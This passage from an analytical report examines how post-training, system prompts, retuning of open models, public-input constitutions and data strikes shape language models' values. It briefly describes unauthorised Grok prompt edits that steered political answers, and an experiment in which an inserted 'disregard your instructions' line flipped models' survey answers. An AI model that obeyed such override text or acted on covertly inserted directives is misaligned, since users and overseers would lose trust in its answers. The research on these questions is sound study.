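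The paper's own figures are somewhat more mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.02 with DPO, 0.11 with PPO and 0.18 with SimPO. On climate change, the respective rises were 0.01, 0.20 and 0.27. A rise of 0.27 is not negligible, though it is smaller than the largest changes from SFT.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually taking similar stances and differing in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of the position at issue and one against it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one.

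With these pairs, the choice of algorithm mattered a lot. In the smaller Llama model, PPO barely changed support for immigration in both versions, because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The model moved further when the researchers weakened this penalty. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the chosen answers favoured immigration, a stance the model already leaned towards after SFT. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards that stance. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, because it largely stops adjusting a model once the chosen answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

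These results suggest a limit to what a developer's critics could gain from a broader pool of raters. Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, and the developer normally supplies those answers. If two answers about immigration express much the same view, it makes little difference whether the raters live in one country or fifty. Even if the answers differ, a model trained using PPO with a strong penalty will keep most of the values the developer set during SFT.

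### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Measurements on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 suggest that preference data can matter more than this. Researchers compared five versions of the 7-billion-parameter assistant, one saved after each step of training: pretraining, SFT on long reasoning, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. They gave each version nearly 44,000 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265. Another language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used these judgments to rank the values.

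The ranking changed most during SFT on ordinary instructions and during DPO. It changed less during SFT on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only results that a program can verify, such as a correct sum. SFT made the model more cautious, partly because the institute included safety examples. DPO then undid some of that caution, although the institute had chosen the preference pairs fairly carefully.

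The finding about DPO does not directly contradict that of Bhatia's team, because the two studies measured different things. Much of the change in Olmo 3 is in how readily it refuses risky requests, and a model can become less cautious without changing the views it expresses on immigration. The institute also used its own preference pairs, in which the two responses may differ more in values than those in UltraFeedback.

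In a further test, the researchers trained Olmo 3 with DPO on pairs of answers in which people had tended to prefer the more harmless one. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than what Olmo 3 would have written by itself. Contributors who agree on what they want from a model can therefore still push it the opposite way if the developer gives them poor answers to compare.

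### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Unlike these experiments, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the balance of opinion among contributors step by step. The researchers selected 200 American survey questions from the Pew Research Center on which the most common answers of Democrats and Republicans fell on opposite sides of the scale. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each, which gave 2,500 training examples, and set the other half aside to test whether opinions carry over to new questions.

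The researchers then made eleven versions of the training set with the same questions. The share of examples with the Democratic answer rose from 0% to 100% in 10-percentage-point steps, and the rest had the Republican answer. They built similar sets for education (college graduates and people with at most a high school education) and religion (evangelical Protestants and everyone else).

The experiments used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. There were five training paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the first experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture, so that the model reached the last stage with roughly neutral opinions.

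To measure the result, the researchers counted the questions on which the model's answer matched each party:

agreement = *D* / (*D* + *R*),

where *D* is the number of matches with the Democratic answer and *R* the number with the Republican one. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each party equally often. The amplification score is the distance by which agreement overshoots the mixture, in the direction of the majority. For a mixture with a Democratic share *p* above 0.5, it is agreement − *p*, and for one below 0.5, it is *p* − agreement.

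When 60% of the examples were Democratic, a Llama model trained with SFT alone had an agreement score of 0.72 and an amplification score of 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic examples, agreement was 0.26 and amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14. A 20-point change in the share of Democratic examples therefore changed the model's agreement score by 46 points.

The table gives the average amplification for Llama and the party questions, in percentage points. It leaves out the even mixture and the two mixtures in which all the answers come from one party.

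| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

Opinions still carried over to questions outside the training set, despite the negative scores there. Agreement rose with the Democratic share, but by less than the share did, and it levelled off when the mixture was very one-sided. On questions the training set covered, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, topic and path.

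If this pattern holds more widely, a model will not represent its contributors in proportion to their numbers, even if the developer uses all their data. A group that makes up 40% of the contributors might see its answers in about a quarter of the model's responses. The developer's choice of training methods also changes how much influence a given share of the data has. Llama reached an agreement score of 0.75 with a 60% Democratic mixture when trained with SFT and then DPO, but needed an 80% mixture to reach 0.74 when trained with SFT, DPO and then GRPO.

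Part of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues recorded the answers. They always took the model's most probable answer, so a model that had perfectly learned a 60% to 40% split on a question would be recorded as choosing the majority's answer 100% of the time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. It mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Leading assistants often do this, so the effect may be weaker in them.

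A more serious problem is that the models had largely learned which option numbers to pick, rather than political opinions. The survey answers were numbered options, often running from strong agreement to strong disagreement. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so a model trained on Democratic answers tended to give Republican ones. The researchers also found that ordinary instruction-tuned models are sensitive to the order of options, so the problem is not unique to this experiment. But the exact scores aren't a reliable guide to free-form conversation, which Bhatia's team measured and Liu's did not.

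### Whether earlier opinions survive

Contributed opinions matter less if the developer can train them away later. Liu and colleagues tested this by first giving eleven Llama models supervised fine-tuning, each on a different data mixture, which produced agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then tried different mixtures in a last stage of training, looking for one that would return each model to equal agreement with both parties. They repeated the experiment with Qwen and OLMo.

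| Training after the first round of SFT | Llama models that never reached neutrality (of 11) | Qwen (of 11) | OLMo (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| GRPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed every political preference the models had learned. Each model became neutral at some second-round mixture of between 40% and 60% Democratic examples, including models first trained only on one party's answers.

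Models trained with DPO retained much more of the first round. An even mixture left them close to where they had started. A Llama model that had first learned only Republican answers needed about 70% Democratic examples to become nearly neutral. With GRPO, the same model stayed Republican whatever the mixture, even when the reward always favoured the Democratic answer. This is expected from the GRPO formula, because a model that never produces a Democratic answer never earns the reward for one.

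The figures for the two longest paths probably overstate how much the combination of methods matters. In those runs the middle stage also used the original mixture, so the models had two rounds of training on the old opinions and only one on the new. Some of their resistance to the new opinions may come from the extra round.

Opinions from the first round can still affect a model after later training has changed them, so two models that give the same answers can differ in how easily a little more training would change those answers. The researchers fine-tuned the finished models on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers to questions outside the test. This flipped 20% of the relevant answers in Qwen models that had kept their first preference throughout, and 55% in those whose preference had changed along the way. The figures for OLMo were 26% and 64%.

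If contributors' answers go into the first round of SFT and the developer continues with DPO or GRPO, their influence can last, and removing it may take a strongly one-sided mixture. But the developer chooses the later training. If it dislikes the result, it can run SFT again on its own examples, and in these experiments a few thousand short ones were enough. Contributors to the first round can therefore have a wide range if the developer keeps its later stages unchanged, but the developer's own range stays as wide as before.

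A contract could change that by setting the order of the stages or forbidding further SFT after the contributors' round. Such a term would be hard to draft, because developers run SFT for many ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model to write better code, and examples meant for one purpose can also convey stances.

### Values in data with no opinions

A developer can pass opinions on to a model without training it on them. In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues used some of their Llama models as teachers. For each path and topic, they chose two teachers that favoured opposite groups and had both answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion. The team then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers.

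The students still leaned towards their teacher's side. When the researchers compared the agreement scores of students from opposite teachers, the difference had the expected sign for every path, topic, test set and student model. The teachers differed by 62.8 points on average, but the students differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

The researchers considered whether the students had merely learned to favour certain numbers. The simplest version of this explanation is unlikely, because the effect also appeared with general knowledge questions, whose options have letters, and with mathematics problems, which have no options. But the final test of the students' opinions used numbered options, so a subtler version remains possible.

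The transfer matters for decentralisation because developers such as the Allen Institute train partly on the outputs of other companies' models. A cooperative could collect every document from its own members and still take on some of another company's leanings if it used that company's model to write its mathematics exercises. A shift of a few points from 5,000 examples is minor, but nobody has measured the effect of the millions of synthetic examples in a large training run, or whether transfer is as consistent from the closed models that developers often use as teachers.

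### System prompts and Grok

The clearest public cases of a system prompt changing a model's answers involve Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had added the line without approval. The company removed it.

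In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said somebody had altered the bot's prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to have staff review future changes and to publish Grok's system prompts.

In the third and most serious incident, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in a series of posts. According to The Verge and other outlets, xAI had added a line to the published prompt a few days earlier, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted the line on 8 July. In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a separate update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions that told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people and to match the tone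 of the post it was answering. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

Users' posts played a part, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's account of the episode suggests, because Grok was echoing extremist views in the conversations it joined. But those posts had been on X before the instructions changed, and Grok had not echoed them in this way. These explanations all come from xAI, and no outsider could inspect the model to confirm them. The timing supports them, since the behaviour appeared and stopped within hours or days, too fast for a new round of pretraining.

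In each case, Grok's answers on a political subject changed although its training data did not. No arrangement for sharing training data would have prevented this, because the prompt was changed after training. The incidents also show the limits of controlling a model through its prompt. People noticed quickly, partly because the answers were so crude, and xAI could reverse the change by deleting a few lines. A subtler instruction, such as describing a policy's costs before its benefits, might go unnoticed for much longer unless the company published the prompt.

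How far a prompt can move a model depends on the model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues added a line to the question telling the model to disregard its instructions and give the opposing party's answer. Across nearly 300 versions of Llama, this flipped an average of 15% of the relevant answers. It flipped 33% in versions whose first round of supervised fine-tuning had been balanced, but only 5% to 7% in those whose first round had given them a clear preference. Opinions that contributors supply early could therefore make a model somewhat harder to steer with later instructions. Commercial assistants would probably be easier to steer than these models because they are trained to follow a wide range of commands, while these models were trained only to choose survey options.

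### Retuning an open model

Advocates of open models can answer much of this by pointing out that a developer has final control over post-training only while nobody else can do it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can give the model another round of supervised fine-tuning, and anyone who runs it can write the system prompt.

The American AI search company Perplexity did this in February 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released with open weights a month earlier. R1 refused to answer many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with official positions. Perplexity said that it had human experts list about 300 such subjects, and that it built a classifier to find questions about them among those its users had agreed to share. It then collected factual answers to the resulting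 40,000 prompts, which were in several languages, and trained R1 on them.

Perplexity published the result as R1 1776. It tested the new version on more than 1,000 questions, with both people and language models as judges. It reported that the model answered questions on the censored subjects about as freely as leading Western models did, and that it kept R1's skill in mathematics and reasoning. In one example, Perplexity asked how a declaration of independence by Taiwan might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, while the retuned one discussed Nvidia's supply chain.

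This evidence comes from Perplexity, the company that did the retuning, and covers a narrow set of subjects. Perplexity did not claim to have changed R1's stances on taxation or immigration, for example. But Liu and colleagues provide some reason to think that others could change such stances. They repeated their training on models that had already been through a developer's post-training. With SFT, the agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average from those of models trained from the base version. On those survey questions, at least, the original developer's post-training did little to prevent someone else from changing the model's answers through further training.

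Forty thousand prompts is a tiny amount of text, and 2,500 examples were enough to change a small model's survey answers. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, so fully retraining it requires a cluster of specialised chips and engineers who can run one. A newspaper or a university could afford to retune a small model, but would probably need a partner to retune a model the size of R1.

Perplexity could retune DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had published the parameters. It didn't need the training data or the consent of the people who wrote it. An open model trained on one company's private data can therefore offer users more choice of values than a closed model trained on data from a thousand contributors. Whoever retunes the model also gains control over its values. People who use R1 1776 get Perplexity's view of which answers are factual, and a single view would again dominate if most users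 relied on that version. But they can switch to another version or make their own.

None of this works on a model whose developer keeps the parameters private. Outsiders cannot run another round of supervised fine-tuning on a closed version of GPT, Claude or Gemini themselves. If a company sells fine-tuning as a service, it checks the customer's examples, and the training changes only that customer's copy. The developer's training and rules also limit what a business can do with its own system prompt. People who use those assistants directly could switch to an open model that someone else has retuned, but that model affects the answers they get only if they switch or if the developer changes its own model to keep them.

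## Crowd ratings and public input to value rules

People who cannot retrain a closed model can still try to influence the judgments its developer trains it on. Some proposals would therefore let more people contribute to the ratings and written rules used in post-training, without changing the text the model learns from earlier. These proposals target a model's values more directly than other proposals for decentralising training data. For example, a rule about political neutrality applies to every answer on immigration, while adding another archive of web pages to the training text may not change any of those answers.

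### How written rules enter training

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec contains hard rules and defaults. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping somebody make a bomb, apply whatever a user asks. Defaults apply until someone gives other instructions, though only explicit instructions can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

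OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people to read, and it does not publish its full training process. In deliberative alignment, one method it mentions, a model is first given the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers requests. OpenAI then trains the model on that reasoning and those answers without showing it the rules, so that it learns to apply them from memory. Training often lags behind the Spec, which usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to reach within three months. A change to the Spec may therefore take a while to affect ChatGPT, or may not work as intended.

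Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and dozens of employees have contributed text. Staff from several departments approve the final version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how the model should interact with teenagers and handle questions with false premises.

Most of the principles in Anthropic's original constitution took the form "Choose the response that is more X", and a grader model used them to compare pairs of answers in place of human raters. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its rules. Claude models use this document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts.

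Under the new constitution, Claude should by default not volunteer opinions on heated political issues. A model that followed this rule would mostly score as neutral on Bhatia and colleagues' measure. So neutrality on immigration is also a value that a company chose, even if many users would have chosen it too.

### Who instructs the raters

The rules behind human ratings are harder to see. The most detailed public accounts, which Chalkidis compiles, date from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and screened applicants partly by how well their ratings agreed with the researchers' own, so an applicant whose sense of what was offensive differed from theirs was less likely to be hired.

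Just over half of the contractors lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Their locations are weak evidence of who set the values, and the researchers acknowledged that their own preferences, and by proxy OpenAI's, shaped the result. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could rank the same answers differently at the two stages.

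Anthropic gave its raters more freedom in 2022 and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hired the most prolific American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later also recruited on Upwork. But the company still used its own judgment, much of it after the raters had finished. It collected the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings separately, set the weight of each afterwards, and discarded comparisons in which the rater had only a weak preference.

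OpenAI and Anthropic both used Upwork, but their more recent documents name no suppliers, and Anthropic mentions only "several data work platforms". Press reports give a partial picture of the market. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI was also winding down its work with the firm. Reuters named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers of a rival, Surge AI.

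The leading laboratories have bought from overlapping suppliers, but nobody outside the laboratories knows what share each supplier provides or how often the same people rate for several laboratories. Even the same raters could produce different data under different instructions, so the overlap matters more for how varied the raters are. If a few firms recruit most of the raters, a new laboratory that buys from those firms adds another set of instructions but few new raters.

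### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public propose the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

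The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria the organisers had set beforehand, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing. The average remaining statement received at most 139 votes, so the organisers had to estimate its support from the votes of a fraction of the participants.

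Software then divided the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the organisers scored each statement by

consensus = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second.

They accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they knew that training worked with a document of that size. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which means about 85% agreement in both groups.

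According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers then merged similar statements and changed their form. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle for choosing between two responses. About half of the concepts and values in the finished document also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

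Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, using the same procedure. The two models did equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine of the social categories tested, with large improvements for disability and physical appearance. In a test based on opinion surveys, however, the two models gave politically similar answers, which were closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives.

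The consensus rule may be part of the reason. The organisers left out a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the two groups. A rule of this kind drops the questions on which the groups disagree, so the model's stance on them has to come from the rest of its training, which Anthropic controlled.

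Two technical decisions also affected how much the public's principles could influence the model. Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, because training gave too much weight to examples about harmlessness. Anthropic reduced that weight after people tested the models. It also used the same training prompts for both constitutions, which it later said was probably a mistake. Few of those prompts were relevant to some of the public's principles, and a principle has little effect if the grader model rarely evaluates a case where it applies.

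### How the same votes produce different rules

The choice of formula can decide which statements win. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100. Statement X has the support of 80% of A and 30% of B, and statement Y has the support of 60% of each group.

| Method | Statement X | Statement Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | (720 + 30) / 1,000 = 75% | (540 + 60) / 1,000 = 60% | X |
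| Multiply the groups' support rates | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | Y |

Pooling favours the majority, while multiplying protects the minority from a rule that most of its members reject. Multiplying also gives each member of the smaller group far more influence. If ten more people in B support X, its score rises from 0.24 to 0.32, but ten more supporters in A would raise it only to about 0.243.

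The result also depends on the number of groups. Suppose the software splits A into three groups of 300 because they disagree about other statements, although X and Y each have the same support in all three. Without any change in votes, X now wins with a score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.15, while Y scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13.

The two formulas reflect different ideas of fairness, and neither is wrong. But participants in such a trial do not choose between them. Huang and colleagues published the votes, which helps because anyone can recalculate the result with another formula.

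### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI asked the public to judge answers rather than write rules. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and scored a list of criteria, to which they could add their own. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers.

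The participants ranked answers and did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared the two sets of rankings, which agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it seems. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI's own model interpreted it. That model had also been trained on human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Different prompts could also have produced a different figure.

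OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and products already in development. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

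LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand summary, gives the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research. The next version of the Spec appeared on 12 September 2025, and OpenAI credits public input for several of its improvements.

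Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published the criteria from the same survey in *CoVal*. They used language-model classifiers to remove unclear and irrelevant criteria, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. They then made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full list includes a request for a clear, one-sided stance and requests for both sides of the argument, but the shorter list keeps only the balanced approach. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the group.

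The full version has a weighting rule of its own:

weight of a criterion = average rating × (number of raters)^¼.

A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average has a weight of 6 × 2 = 12, because sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 9, and that nobody else saw, has a weight of 9.

In a follow-up with 982 raters and new answers to 140 of the prompts, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of pairs, so they reflect the group's preferences reasonably well but predict any one member's poorly.

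### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Other researchers have published ratings without settling on one set of rules. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the competing answers. Bhatia and colleagues later used the participants' prompts for their stance questions. Each participant also completed a survey about their background and views, so a developer can see which groups preferred which answers and choose how much weight to give each group. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used the data to show that the choice of raters affects which models rank highest.

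Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses a problem that a wider pool of raters cannot solve, which is that several answers sampled from one model tend to express similar values. This similarity fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for why ratings often change so little. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* and found far more variety in their preferences than in the answers of 21 leading models.

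The researchers solved this by prompting the model to give answers that differed from one another. Training methods then learned people's differing preferences much better, and the researchers used this approach to collect nearly 200,000 comparisons. The improvement is good evidence that the choice of answers can matter as much as the choice of raters.

The table shows who carried out each step in these projects.

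| Step | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | The organisers, through a survey company | OpenAI | The researchers | Meta's team |
| Choosing the questions | Participants, after 21 opening statements from the organisers | OpenAI | Participants, within types of conversation that the researchers set | Meta's team chose how to generate the competing answers |
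| Removing material | Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI | The researchers | Meta's team |
| Aggregating | The organisers | OpenAI | Whoever uses the data | Whoever uses the data |
| Translating into training data | The organisers | OpenAI | Whoever uses the data | Whoever uses the data |
| Deciding on adoption | Anthropic | OpenAI | Whoever uses the data | Whoever uses the data |

Federated training can let groups score a model's answers themselves. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) had each group score answers locally and send only the scores to a central server, which combined them by taking the average, the lowest or the highest. They also tested a rule that adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has matched that group's preferences so far. In their question-answering tests, this rule treated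 the groups most evenly and kept the overall match to their preferences competitive.

As with federated averaging of parameters, the coordinator chooses the rule for combining contributions. Suppose three groups score one answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all three score another at 0.5. The first answer ranks higher by average score, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 0.5 to 0.1. Keeping the ratings private protects the people who gave them but makes it harder for outsiders to check what a different rule would have produced.

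### Whether the company has to listen

The case for public input starts with publishing the rules. A user who dislikes an answer can check the Model Spec to see whether OpenAI intended it, but can't check confidential rater guidelines. People can also argue about a written rule before a company applies it to a model. OpenAI promises in the Spec never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. If xAI had made and kept such a promise, it could not have used the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism in Grok's answers.

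Public input has also changed the documents, at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. With Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added a principle to Claude's constitution encouraging respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks the principle most likely came from the Collective Constitutional AI trial. It is one of dozens, but it went into a commercial product, whereas the two models in the trial were experiments.

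The main objection is that all of this input is advisory. Participants could not vote on the final documents or block the release of a model that didn't follow their input. A company can also stop asking for public input. Anthropic's staff wrote the 2026 constitution, and in its account of that work the company mentions outside experts but no public vote like the one in 2023.

A company may have good reasons to refuse a popular request. OpenAI points out that its participants judged single answers without having to consider effects such as mass political persuasion. It is also not obvious that 1,000 people who read English should set rules for users everywhere. These are arguments for better procedures, perhaps with more time for discussion, but they do not show that the developer should have the last word. Because the developer does have it, public input does not limit which values it can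 choose.

A company could change that by binding itself in advance to adopt any statement that passes a fixed threshold, and by letting an outside body recruit the participants, moderate the statements and count the votes. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might oversee such decisions.

The outside body would still need to know whether the model followed the rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their model followed its constitution. OpenAI has since released test scenarios for the Model Spec, which outsiders can use to compare its models' answers with its stated intentions. Training is harder to hand over to outsiders. Anthropic reports that the team behind the 2023 trial doubted it could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers. Even a public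 body with binding powers would therefore probably depend on the company's engineers to carry out its decisions.

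## What data suppliers can do to influence a model

Public input changes a model's rules only as far as the developer accepts it, but people who supply data can act without the developer's agreement. They can withdraw their data, change it as a group, or publish so much text that developers end up collecting it. Large, well-organised suppliers can do this far more effectively than individuals, and some of the best organised are governments.

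### Withholding data

*Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that an organisation has less to train and run its systems on. Website owners usually withhold data with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they want to keep out. The file is only a request, so an owner who wants to enforce it needs a login, a paywall or software that blocks the crawler. None of these measures removes copies that crawlers have already made or that other sites have posted. A publisher can also refuse free access in order to sell the developer a licence.

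People whose data a company already holds can ask for deletion. The company then has to retrain its model or use machine unlearning, which removes the effect of particular data without starting again. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats such requests as a form of data strike. Earlier simulations by Vincent and colleagues, which made simple assumptions about which data people delete, showed that strikes can affect recommender systems. The newer paper analyses the company's worst case, in which people delete the data whose loss changes the model most, though few real strikers would know which data those are.

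*Data Leverage* suggests predicting a strike's effect from learning curves, which relate a model's performance to the amount of training data. Suppose a model's error is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the amount of data. The error then rises by only about 0.1% if the suppliers of 1% of the data leave, and by about 7% if the suppliers of half the data leave.

This calculation treats all data as interchangeable, but some suppliers are hard to replace. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a public multilingual web corpus comes from state-funded media. Editorially independent public broadcasters supplied 6.8% of the Māori pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic ones. A developer would find those pages harder to replace than an English-language newspaper, because there is plenty of other English news.

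Most of the measured effects of removing data are on a model's skills, as when Shi and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news expert. Tice and colleagues found a change in values, but they had filtered out most of the text on the subject they tested. A single newspaper that withdrew its articles would remove a far smaller share of what has been written about a subject such as immigration.

A strike can also move a model's values away from the strikers' own. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages about a carbon tax, 6,000 of them in favour, and the model's stance follows the balance. If a newspaper withdraws 100 favourable passages, the favourable share falls from 60% to 59.6%. If a coalition withdraws 3,000, it falls to about 43%.

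Something like this may be happening with news. Li and colleagues divided state-funded outlets into editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and state-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. In English web crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The researchers attribute this to publishers opting out of crawlers.

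The 93% figure uses 2025 labels for every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State-funded media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025, and the count excludes private newspapers. It also describes the corpus, not any model trained on it. Still, opting out has probably made the free supply of news less independent. A rich developer can buy licences to replace the missing journalism, but a decentralised project that relies on public crawls usually cannot.

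### Changing data as a group

Contributors who stay can coordinate what they supply. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, modelled a group that agrees on a change to its members' own data. The firm then trains on the mixture

*P* = *αP*\* + (1 − *α*)*P*₀,

where *P*₀ is the ordinary data, *P*\* is the group's altered data and *α* is the group's share of the total. In the simplest case, the firm trains a classifier, and the group wants it to give a chosen label to anything with a certain feature. The group's success, *S*(*α*), is the proportion of test items with the feature that get the chosen label. If members can change both the content and the labels of their data, then

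*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *α*) / *α*] × [((1 − *ε*)*Δ* + *ε*) / (1 − 2*ε*)] × *ξ*.

The terms are as follows:

- (1 − *α*) / *α* is the amount of everyone else's data divided by the group's.
- *ξ* (xi) is an upper limit on how much of the ordinary data has the feature.
- *Δ* (delta) is the largest gap, in ordinary data with the feature, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the chosen one. It is 0 if the chosen label is always at least tied for first place and can be as high as 1.
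- *ε* (epsilon) measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

Suppose the group has 1% of the data, the feature appears in at most 0.1% of the rest, *Δ* is 1 and the classifier is perfect. The group is then guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. A group with 0.1% of the data is guaranteed only 1 − 999 × 0.001, or 0.1%. If the classifier is worse, with an *ε* of 0.1, the larger group's guarantee falls to about 88%, because a firm that fits its data less closely also fits the group's data less closely.

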